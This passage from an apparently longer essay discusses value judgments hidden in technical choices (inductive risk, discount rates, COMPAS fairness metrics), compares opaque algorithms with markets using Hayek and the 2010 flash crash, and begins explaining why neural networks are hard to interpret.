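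London accepts the objection that a trial justifies only the use it tested. He discusses a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking was correct because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital could use the model to predict deaths under its existing practice, but if it used the ranking to decide who could safely go home, some patients with asthma would probably die. London would therefore restrict such systems to the tasks on which researchers have tested them.

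Drugs raise the same problem, since patients are often older or sicker than the people in the trial. A doctor who knows only that a drug worked in the trial has to guess how it will affect such patients. An explanation can help, just as knowing why one bridge stands lets an engineer calculate whether a longer one will. But theories can also mislead doctors about this, as they did with radical mastectomy. It is therefore sensible to use an explanation to suggest where a result might not hold, and then run another trial to find out.

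Governments often cannot test a policy in a controlled trial. A central bank, for example, cannot set one interest rate for half the country and another for the rest. Its economists therefore have a greater need to give reasons that other economists can examine than a doctor prescribing lithium, which has been tested in trials.

### When deference is reasonable

People can reasonably defer to experts whose reasoning they cannot follow if rival experts can follow it and gain by exposing errors, and if outsiders can see some of the results and have a way to enter the field.

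Hardwig is confident that experts will detect bias in a colleague, but that requires someone to check the colleague's work. He notes that scientists rarely repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it seems wrong. Rival experts therefore need a motive to check, such as a reputation to make or a client who is paying them to find mistakes. They also need to be able to follow the expert's reasoning, and they might be unable to if the expert were a superintelligence.

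Rival experts who trained together can share a mistake, as the surgeons did, so visible results matter. But visible results help only if someone has the power to act on them. Many people who received a Robodebt letter could see from their payslips that they owed nothing, yet the scheme ran for years.

It is enough if some outsiders can qualify in the field and report back to the rest. Not everyone needs to be able to qualify, and Hardwig doubts that he could master the mathematics of relativity however hard he tried. Newcomers may also notice what insiders miss. Goldman mentions feminist philosophers' argument that a field may overlook relevant evidence if it excludes some viewpoints. A profession that admits only people who already share its assumptions will look more united than its evidence warrants.

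Aeronautical engineering meets all three conditions. A cognitive island may have plenty of rivals and newcomers, but without results that outsiders can recognize, the public can never tell from their arguments who is right. The nurse's assessment of the disability applicant does worse, because no rival examined the applicant that day and the nurse will probably never learn whether she was wrong. An appeal at which the applicant's own doctor could question the assessment would at least give the nurse a rival.

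## Value judgments hidden inside technical choices

Suppose a disability agency refuses anyone who scores below forty points, a threshold that a statistician chose because it produced the fewest wrong decisions in a sample of past claims. An applicant can dispute her points, and her doctor can dispute the nurse's assessment, but they usually cannot challenge the threshold itself. The statistician's technical reason contains a value judgment, because counting all errors equally treats refusing a disabled person as no worse than paying someone who did not qualify. Many people would disagree with that judgment if they noticed it.

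### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot deal with this risk without making moral judgments:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
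3. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is a moral question, so scientists make moral judgments as part of their work.

Rudner thought the usual arguments for this conclusion were weak. Scientists' values affect which topics they study, for example, but a defender of neutral science can reply that they choose a topic before the science begins. The decision in step 2 is harder to exclude because the scientist makes it while doing the science. Rudner pointed out that people would demand stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

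A little algebra shows how much stronger. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, A the harm of accepting it if it is false, and R the harm of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim carries an expected harm of (1 − p)A, and rejecting it carries pR. Accepting is therefore better when p is above A/(A + R). The harms in this table are invented:

| Claim | Harm of wrongly accepting (A) | Harm of wrongly rejecting (R) | Probability needed |
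|---|---|---|---|
| The buckles are sound | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| The drug is not lethal | 999 | 1 | 99.9% |
| The applicant qualifies (errors equally bad) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The applicant qualifies (wrongful refusal three times as bad) | 1 | 3 | 25% |

The statistician who minimized errors used the third row, perhaps without knowing it. Conventions can hide such choices from the experts who make them. Many researchers accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5 percent of the time. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about that level or the other customary ones.

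### Reporting the odds instead

Scientists could try to avoid these value judgments by reporting probabilities and letting other people decide what to do. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued for this approach because no single decision to accept a claim can suit everyone who uses it. Suppose tests make it fairly likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That may be enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but not for a doctor inoculating a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the claim for both of them may give at least one the wrong advice, but if she reports the probability, each can weigh the risk. Similarly, the agency's statistician could estimate each applicant's chance of qualifying and leave the cutoff to the legislature.

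Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 30 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30 percent, which raises the same question of whether her evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He conceded that the objection was a serious difficulty for his view, and that physics textbooks state their laws without attaching probabilities.

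Rudner's reply shows that a choice remains, but not that it matters much. The applicant has little reason to care which sound method the statistician used if another would have given 31 percent, but the choice may decide her case if another would have given 55 percent. Philosophers also disagree about whom the argument covers. Markus Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, concludes that the argument does not show that a perfect scientist must use values, though scientists sometimes should. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments, partly because public decisions differ from private ones. An adviser's beliefs can be finely graded, but she has to express them in a form officials can use.

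### Counting tumors in rats

The philosopher Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 and extended it to the stages of research before anyone accepts a conclusion. Her main example is dioxins, toxic by-products of processes such as burning waste and bleaching paper. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years, with 50 female rats at each dose. Regulators relied heavily on the study's liver tumor counts.

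Pathologists examined the liver slides from one dioxin study three times and reached a different count each time. The first count was for the original study, the second for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1980, and the third at the paper industry's request in 1990. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on some slides and settled them by majority vote. Classing every doubtful slide as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needlessly strict rules, while classing them all as harmless may leave the public exposed. After the 1990 count, Maine relaxed its rules.

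The standard precaution against bias is to hide from pathologists which animals received which dose. That would not have worked well here, because the higher doses also caused visible liver damage.

Regulators then had to decide whether dioxin has a safe dose. The rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumors than untreated rats. This could mean that the dose was safe, or that 50 rats were too few to reveal a small effect, such as one extra case in a hundred. Countries that assumed a safe threshold set limits about 100 times higher than countries that assumed there was none, such as the United States. A toxicologist could defend either assumption, but each would hurt different people if it were wrong.

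Betz (2013) replies in *In defence of the value free ideal* that scientists do not have to choose. He wants to keep values out of scientific findings because he thinks elected institutions, not a handful of experts, should set a society's goals. Scientists can report a range of tumor counts, run the calculation with and without a threshold, or say that they do not know. His "frank scientist" tells ministers which outcomes of a policy are possible and which she can rule out, and leaves them to decide how much risk to take. Betz's real-world model is the guidance for writing reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and suggests what report writers may say in each.

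Douglas had objected that scientists also make a value judgment when they decide that an estimate of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the statement that coal burns, which nobody thinks calls for moral judgment.

Betz is probably right that a weak enough claim always exists. But a regulator who must set one limit for dioxin has to choose a figure from whatever range the scientists report, so hedging passes the value judgment from the scientists to the ministry. That is an improvement if ministers know they are making the judgment. Hedging also requires the pathologists to record which slides were doubtful, because if they publish only totals, nobody later in the process can see or reopen their judgments. Betz accepts that scientists may lack the time or ability to identify every uncertainty, but treats this as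 a reason to try harder.

### What a future dollar is worth

Values can also enter a calculation directly as an input. When economists compare present costs with future benefits, they discount the benefits, shrinking them by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. To value 1,000 dollars of damage that will occur in 100 years, they divide it by (1 + r)^100, where r is the annual discount rate. At 1.4 percent the damage is worth about 249 dollars today, and at 4.3 percent about 15. Spending 100 dollars now to prevent it is therefore worthwhile at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

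This gap lies behind the best-known dispute in climate economics. In a 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern used a discount rate of about 1.4 percent and called for strong, immediate action. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, used rates closer to 4.3 percent and recommended a slower start. Both calculated their rates with the formula r = δ + ηg, where g is the growth of consumption per person and η (eta) measures how much less an extra dollar matters to richer people. The other term, δ (delta), discounts future people's welfare merely because it comes later.

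Stern set δ at 0.1 percent, and only to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, that gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. Values close to those in Nordhaus's later work, with δ at 1.5 percent, η at 1.45 and growth of about 1.9 percent, give a rate of roughly 4.3 percent. With δ at 0.1 percent, welfare a century from now counts for about 90 percent as much as the same welfare today, compared with about 23 percent when δ is 1.5 percent.

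Nordhaus would object to calling the choice of discount rate purely moral. He argued that the rate should match the returns people earn on investments, because a society that accepts a poor return on climate policy could have invested the money elsewhere and left its descendants richer. This is a good argument if the society would in fact invest the money for them. But market returns reflect the preferences of people alive now, and using them to decide what the living owe to people not yet born is itself a moral position.

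In the United States, the White House budget office issues guidance on the discount rates agencies should use. The 2003 version called for 3 and 7 percent. A November 2023 revision lowered the default to 2 percent, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to withdraw it and restore the older guidance.

| Annual rate | Who used it | Value today of 1,000 dollars in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
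| 1.4% | Stern | $249 |
| 2% | US default from 2023 | $138 |
| 3% | US guidance of 2003, restored in 2025 | $52 |
| 4.3% | Nordhaus, roughly | $15 |
| 7% | US guidance of 2003, restored in 2025 | $1.15 |

Agencies also put a price on reducing the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay 137 dollars to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay 13.7 million dollars to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that figure for 2024. In the early 2000s the EPA tried valuing the lives of people over seventy at 37 percent less than those of younger people. Critics called this the "senior death discount", and the agency dropped it in 2003. The nickname made people aware that someone had chosen the discount, although the method was no easier to understand than before.

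In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing two major air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. It argued that its earlier figures had implied more precision than the science supported. This looks like the modesty that Betz recommends, but when officials add up a rule's costs and benefits, a benefit without a figure can easily end up counted as zero, which is almost certainly wrong. A range would have conveyed the uncertainty without this effect.

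### COMPAS and the meaning of a fair score

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend, was first about a trade secret but soon extended to other issues. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest, including whether a parent ever went to jail. The software gives each defendant scores from 1 to 10, which its maker labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10).

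In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing Eric Loomis, although neither he nor the court could inspect the formula. As Rost recounts, the court required written warnings about the tool's limits and barred judges from treating the score as decisive.

Reporters found a way to test COMPAS without the formula. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained two years of scores from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, under the state's open-records law. They matched the scores to criminal records and checked who was arrested again within two years. Counting medium and high scores as flags, they found:

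| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who were arrested again | 63% | 59% |
| People not arrested again who had been flagged | 45% | 23% |
| People arrested again who had been rated low | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that the tool was biased against black defendants. The maker, then called Northpointe and now equivant, relied on the first row. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge of bias and defends the scales as equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica accepted that about 60 percent of flagged people in each group went on to reoffend. The two sides therefore largely agreed about the numbers but not about which of them measured fairness.

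Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why a better formula could not easily satisfy both sides. Let p be the base rate (the share of a group who reoffend), PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway. These quantities are linked:

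FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Imagine two groups of 3,000 defendants with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both. Only the base rates differ:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (65%) | 975 | 780 |
| Everyone flagged, if 60% of them reoffend | 1,625 | 1,300 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 650 | 520 |
| People who do not reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
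| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

In both groups, 60 percent of the people the tool flags will reoffend, but a person who will not reoffend is much likelier to be flagged in the first group. To lower that group's false positive rate to 29 percent without missing more reoffenders, the tool would have to flag fewer of its members who will not reoffend. About 69 percent of the people flagged in the first group would then reoffend, compared with 60 percent in the second, so a flag would no longer mean the same thing in both groups. In Chouldechova's Broward County data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended.

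The conflict shrinks as predictions improve. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates would be 10 and about 7 percent. But COMPAS is much less accurate than that, so someone has to choose between two kinds of fairness. A judge has reason to want a score to mean the same for everyone, while a defendant who will not reoffend has reason to want the same chance of being wrongly labeled high risk as others who will not reoffend. Chouldechova writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

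Publishing the code would not have settled this choice, because the formula uses only rates that anyone can calculate from scores and outcomes. It applies equally to a secret program, a published checklist or a judge's hunches. Publication would have helped with other problems, for instance by letting a defendant check whether a clerk's typing error had raised his score.

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than ordinary people could. They showed each of 400 online participants short descriptions of 50 Broward County defendants, with facts such as age, current charge and past offenses. On average the participants predicted correctly 62 percent of the time, against 65 percent for COMPAS. Participants who were not told the defendants' race still wrongly flagged about 37 percent of the black defendants who did not reoffend, against about 27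 percent of the white ones, so unequal errors can arise without an algorithm.

equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that the risk score uses only six inputs, not 137, and that equal accuracy confirmed that COMPAS works well. While the formula stayed secret, critics could not easily check the company's count.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result. But the original participants had learned after each guess whether they were right, which judges rarely do. Without this feedback, participants predicting violent crime were right 60 percent of the time, and COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time. Only 11 percent of defendants were arrested again for violent crime, so someone who predicted that nobody would reoffend would also have scored 89 percent, which makes accuracy a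 poor measure here. The better evidence for algorithms is that they ranked people by risk better than the participants did, especially when they had more information about each person.

None of these comparisons shows where the cutoff should be. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. By Rudner's reasoning, a court using the low estimate should flag anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 28 percent, and a court using the high one should flag anyone above 6 percent. The high estimate would mean flagging almost everybody, which suggests that few people accept it.

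The answer also depends on how common the crime is. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates that if 3 percent of defendants would commit a violent offense, only about 12 percent of those whom COMPAS flags for violence would do so. A court that detained everyone flagged would therefore detain eight or nine people to prevent one violent offense. Whether that is acceptable is a value judgment that statistics cannot settle.

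Defining "reoffend" is a further choice. ProPublica, following the company's own definition, counted new arrests, not new crimes. If police patrol one neighborhood more heavily, its residents will have a higher base rate even if they commit no more crime than people elsewhere. The error in the records then enters the fairness calculation as if it were a fact about the defendants.

### Who writes the standard

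In the European Union, similar choices are passing from legislators to technical committees. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, "sufficiently representative" data, and remaining risk that the provider judges acceptable. Two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, are turning these phrases into detailed specifications. A company that follows the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act.

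In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the Act leaves hard ethical questions open and that standard-setters lack the democratic legitimacy to answer them. They propose that standards should mostly require providers to disclose the information others need to judge a system, and should not define what counts as fair or acceptable.

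This is close to Jeffrey's advice and has a similar weakness. A standard that requires developers to report error rates by group must still specify which rates and which groups. But it can require several measures at once, like those in ProPublica's table, so that readers can see the choice between them.

The committees missed their 2025 deadline for the standards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were to apply from August 2026, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring. Parliament and the member states both backed a delay in 2026. People may also have to buy the finished standards, since standards bodies usually sell them. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about toy safety, that the public interest required the release of standards that form part of EU law. Even with a free copy, a benefits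 claimant would not learn what the committee had considered and rejected.

### A choice that nobody points out

The remedy test has no obvious place for hidden value judgments. The US government publishes its discount rates, and any economist can follow the calculation, yet someone who reads that the costs of a climate rule exceed its benefits may not learn that a different rate would have reversed the result. Any of the three kinds of opacity can also conceal a value judgment, such as the cutoff in a secret formula or a threshold in a standard full of jargon. Before training a machine learning model, engineers choose which errors it should minimize, so they could explain that choice even if nobody could explain the resulting model.

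Recalculating a result with a different choice that somebody else would defend removes this opacity. Betz recommends doing this by varying the assumptions, and ProPublica did it by counting the errors in a way the company had not.

Usually only a few of the hundreds of choices in an analysis change the outcome, and a report should list only those, since a full list would bury the reader. Finding them is harder, because experts who share a set of values may not notice that they are relying on them. Rival experts therefore need to differ in what they care about as well as in what they know.

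One more sentence in the letter would make it much more useful to the woman who applied for the disability allowance. It could explain that she scored 38, that the agency set the threshold at 40 by treating a wrongful refusal as no worse than a wrongful payment, and that she would have qualified if the agency had treated a wrongful refusal as three times as bad.

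## Markets whose outcomes nobody understands

An applicant who learns that the agency set its threshold at forty points can at least ask who chose that number, but a tenant whose rent has gone up by 9 percent may find nobody to ask. Her landlord and the other landlords will each tell her that they charge what the others charge.

Nobody decides the general level of rents, so it is not opaque in the sense used so far, which applies only to decisions. But it affects a tenant as much as a letter from an agency would, and people seldom demand an explanation of it. That suggests an argument for algorithms that nobody understands, since people already seem to live with something similar.

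### Hayek and the price of tin

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, explains how an economy can work although nobody in it understands the whole. Hayek argued against central planning because a planner would need to bring together knowledge that exists only in scattered pieces, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty. He thought statistics could not capture this knowledge because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, even though those differences may matter.

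Hayek's example of how people manage without a planner is tin. Suppose a source of supply disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A canning firm that has heard of neither event switches to another material, which raises that material's price, and the firms that use it start to economize too. Perhaps a handful of people know the original cause, yet tens of thousands change what they do, and in the right direction. Hayek called this a "marvel" and thought people would have acclaimed the price system as one of the greatest triumphs of the human mind if somebody had designed it.

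Hayek considered it significant that the cause of a tin shortage does not matter to tin users. That is true for this week's order, but a firm deciding whether to rebuild its factory around aluminum would want to know whether a strike has closed the mine for a month or the ore has run out.

In his 1974 Nobel lecture in economics, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek applied the same point to economists. Prices and wages depend on facts about everyone who trades, and no observer can collect them all. For such complex phenomena, he argued, economists can make only "pattern predictions", which describe the general character of what will happen but not particular events. He compared this to watching a ball game. A spectator who knows the rules of various games will soon know which one this is and what kinds of moves to expect, but to predict the score she would need to know the state of each player's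 attention, heart and muscles at every moment. Economists can still test pattern predictions, because they can turn out false. An economist might predict that a cap on rents will cause a shortage of apartments without being able to predict which family will go without one.

Hayek blamed missing facts rather than the theory, and thought a computer could easily do the rest if economists had all the facts. By the remedy test, then, a market is more like the disability claim whose reason was scattered among several offices than like a mind too strange to follow. But nobody could ever collect all the facts about a market, because many would be out of date before anyone had written them down.

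### The flash crash

Stock exchanges give investigators a more complete record than most markets do, because computers record every order. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, although no news explained the collapse. Much of the early selling was in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), spent nearly five months reconstructing the events. According to the edited summary of their report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the afternoon went like this:

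| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | With the market already falling, a mutual fund company starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, through an automated program |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, trade over 27,000 contracts and end up with only about 200 more; the price falls another 1.7 percent |
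| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halts E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price then starts to recover |
| From about 2:45 | Many firms' systems for trading individual shares pause themselves, and some shares trade at a cent or at 100,000 dollars |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are back to normal |

The mutual fund's program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 100,000, it would sell 9,000, although nobody new wanted to buy. The program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell that many, with people placing some of the orders.

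The one-cent prices had a simpler cause. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, had to keep quoting prices even when they did not want to trade, so they posted absurd prices that nobody was meant to accept. When the serious offers disappeared, only the absurd ones were left. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from 39.98 dollars to one cent and returned to 39.51 within about four minutes.

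The regulators' staffs concluded that a large automated sale in a nervous market set off the fall, and that so many firms withdrawing at once made it worse. In his statement *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, read their report as showing that there was "no one culprit".

Later researchers disagreed about which causes of the Flash Crash mattered most. In *The Flash Crash* (2011), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders in the E-mini did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, which is evidence against the idea that their programs suddenly began to behave differently. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) lists several other explanations, including overloaded price feeds and a spiral in which prices become less informative as trading declines, which drives away more traders.

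In 2015 the US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, so that other traders would expect prices to fall. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but the plea did not establish what effect his orders had. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, examined every order in the E-mini's order book, millisecond by millisecond. They found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They judged it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash, but found the official account consistent with their data.

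Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 began to arrive late at about the time the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started to label the reports as late, and prices began to recover immediately. The researchers could not explain this pattern. The delay may have frightened traders away, or the frantic trading may have caused the delay. The regulators' staffs had not considered delays the main cause of the crash.

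Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen blamed the crash on a breakdown in arbitrage, the practice of buying something in one market and selling it in another where it costs more, which normally keeps prices in line. On their account, the mutual fund company was itself a victim and lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling in a market that had become cut off from the others. In their paper, also titled *The Flash Crash*, they call their evidence "suggestive". Yueshen wrote in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that "we still don't understand the true cause".

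Some of these explanations are compatible, since a large sale, nervous traders and broken links between markets could all have contributed. But nobody can tell from the records how much each contributed, because they cover only what traders did, not what they would have done in other circumstances. Aldrich and colleagues point out that nobody can replay the afternoon and that analysts do not have the specifications of the trading programs. Hayek's point about missing facts therefore applies even here. In this respect a market can be harder to investigate than a model, because an agency can rerun its model with one entry changed, as Felten suggested, but nobody can rerun May 6 without the 75,000 contracts.

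### From markets to algorithms

Danaher takes his comparison of algocracies with markets and bureaucracies from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who treats prices, laws and algorithms as different ways of guiding what people do. The three systems overlap, as they did on May 6, when programs were responding to prices that other programs had moved. If all three are ways of steering people, it is natural to ask why opacity that people tolerate in one should count against another. The argument goes roughly like this:

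1. People accept market outcomes that nobody understands.
2. If they are right to do so, the fact that nobody understands an outcome is not a sufficient reason to reject it.
3. Some algorithmic decisions are outcomes that nobody understands.
4. People should therefore not reject those decisions merely because nobody understands them.

This conclusion seems right but modest, since patients who take lithium already show that people can reasonably accept something nobody can explain. The stronger conclusion that algorithmic decisions are as acceptable as market prices would follow only if the algorithms also had whatever makes market prices acceptable.

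### How far people accept market outcomes

People accept market outcomes only up to a point. Many governments limit rents, set minimum wages and support people who lose their jobs. After the flash crash, the exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40 p.m. Someone who had sold a share 55 percent below its 2:40 price had to bear the loss, and traders complained that the process was not transparent. On June 10, well before its staff had finished the report, the SEC approved "circuit breakers", which stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price has moved 10 percent in the previous five.

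A supporter of the argument could reply that these are exceptions and that people leave most prices alone, but people do so partly because there is a safety net. Even Hayek supported a minimum income for people who could not earn one in the market. The disability allowance is part of that net. It is there to support a woman with a spinal injury who cannot find work, and if a model refuses her the allowance, she may have nothing else. The comparison with markets is therefore weakest as a defense of opaque algorithms in welfare offices, where some are already in use.

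Some philosophers also doubt that people should accept markets as readily as they do. *Freedom and the Invisible Hand* (Franklin-Hall 2025) discusses Waheed Hussain, who agreed with Hayek that markets are efficient but thought them potentially "authoritarian". Hussain objected that markets draw people into patterns of work and consumption while bypassing their own judgment about those patterns. If he was right, comparing algorithms to markets could count against both.

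### Whether anyone decides

In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), Hayek argued that only conduct can be just or unjust. If a new mine opens abroad and a Cornish tin miner loses his job, that is a misfortune, but on this view nobody has treated him unjustly, because nobody decided that he should lose it.

According to Franklin-Hall, Hussain replies that markets depend on rules that people deliberately made, including property, contract and competition law, and that governments keep adjusting these rules to make the economy efficient. Hodgson (2025), in *Patterns, Prices, and Powers*, stresses that states impose the rules through politics and that nobody can choose whether to be subject to them, so they need a justification. If lawmakers could change rules that they know regularly leave miners destitute, keeping those rules is also conduct, and people can call it unjust without giving up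 Hayek's principle.

This reply applies to the rules but not to each outcome, since a parliament that passes a contract law does not decide the price of tin. The same seems true of a machine-learning model. Engineers choose what it should predict, but training produces the rule that gives a particular woman a low score, and nobody chose that rule. The agency, however, adopts the score as its own decision and refuses her the money, while nobody adopts the price of tin as a decision. By Hayek's own principle, the refusal can therefore be unjust, even if no official could have explained the score.

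### Acting on what one knows

A manufacturer who thinks the price of tin is absurd can wait, find a substitute or bet that the price will fall, and what she does affects the price. Hayek valued the price system partly because it lets people use their own knowledge in this way. An applicant assessed by an agency's model knows better than anyone what she cannot do on a bad day, but the model can take account of this only if the form has a box for it. Hayek made the same objection to planners who relied on statistics, so the model is more like those planners than like a market. Modern models can use far more detail than the statistics of 1945, which weakens the objection. But the applicant still cannot act on what she knows if the agency leaves it out.

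Franklin-Hall discusses Hussain's example of a gym teacher who wants his students to run. He can order them to, or he can organize a soccer match and give the winners better grades. The students will run either way, but an order requires them to set aside their own view of whether running is worthwhile, while in the match the other team's running only changes what they have to do to win. Franklin-Hall thinks competition in a market works like the match. A refused claim is closer to the order, because unless the claimant wins an appeal, it settles what she will receive, whatever she thinks she is entitled to.

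Markets do not always offer a way out. People can turn down any one apartment, but they have to live somewhere. But some algorithmic decisions are fairly easy to escape. A borrower rejected by one bank's model can try another bank, unless all the banks buy their scores from the same company. Someone applying to a government agency usually has only one agency to go to.

### Prices and verdicts

The refusal implies that the woman is less disabled than she claims, so she may need an explanation to correct her file or defend her honesty. A buyer of tin does not have this reason to want one, because the price of tin is not about any of the people who buy it.

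Wages are a harder case because, although they are prices, people easily take a low one as a judgment of their worth. Hayek thought this was a mistake, because pay reflects what a person's work is worth to others, which depends on luck as well as merit. His answer is less convincing when a company uses a model to set a price for each customer, as some insurers do. A driver's premium depends on what the insurer has inferred about her, so she has much the same reason as the applicant to ask what the insurer inferred. That reason applies when an outcome depends on a judgment about a particular person, as some market prices do.

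### Switching it off

Markets and complicated models can both work in ways that nobody fully understands, but people have more control over the models. Officials at the agency approved the model's objective, and they can withdraw the model and have nurses and caseworkers decide again. Lawmakers may want markets to be efficient, but nobody set an objective for the tin market as engineers do for a model. A government that closed the tin market would need some other way to decide who gets tin. On May 6, the futures exchange could stop trading for five seconds, but it could not choose the price at which people would start buying again.

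An agency that can switch off a model without understanding it could copy the circuit breaker, which responds to the size of a price change, whatever its cause. For example, the agency could send cases back to human assessors whenever refusals rose by 10 percent in a month, or whenever the model cut someone's support by a fifth or more. The second rule would have applied often in Arkansas, where many people lost that much home care. Officials there could have written such rules without reading the algorithm, though the rules would miss errors that affect few people or build up slowly.

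## Why machine-learning systems are hard to explain even for their makers

An agency can add a circuit breaker to a model it does not understand, but that does not explain to a refused applicant why she scored low. In Arkansas, a patient reader could have found the reason in 16 pages, but if an agency scores claims with a large neural network, even the engineers who built it can open every file and still not find the reason.

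### Rules that nobody wrote

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. Engineers choose the number and arrangement of the weights, but a process called training sets their values.

A model with a single weight shows how training works. Suppose it predicts how many points a human assessor would give an applicant by multiplying x, the number of daily tasks she cannot do, by a weight w, which starts at 2. In one past case the applicant could not do three tasks and the assessor gave her 12 points (y), but the model predicts only 6. Training corrects the weight a little:

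new w = w − 0.01 × 2x(wx − y)

The expression 2x(wx − y) is the slope of the squared error, (wx − y)², so subtracting a small multiple of it from the weight reduces the error. The weight rises from 2 to 2.36, and the prediction from 6 to 7.08. A second correction takes the weight to about 2.66, and after a few dozen it settles near 4. Anyone can then read a rule of four points per task from the weight, even though nobody wrote that rule.

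Large networks learn in much the same way, except that training adjusts billions of weights at once, over a vast number of examples. Each adjustment depends on the current values of the other weights, so a single weight usually means nothing by itself. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text, and in the process they develop their own strategies for solving problems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

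The source code does little to explain why a system refused a claim, because nearly the same program can run a network that scores claims and one that writes poems. Similarly, reading Excel's source code wouldn't reveal Idaho's spending formula.

People can read some of the rules that computers learn from data. For example, a program can use past cases to build a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a verdict. A tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million endings, but each applicant answers at most 20 questions, and a clerk could print them in her letter. A large neural network has no comparably short series of steps that the clerk could print.

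| | Ten-line formula | Decision tree, 20 questions deep | Network with 100 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What set the rule | Officials | A program that sorted past cases | Training |
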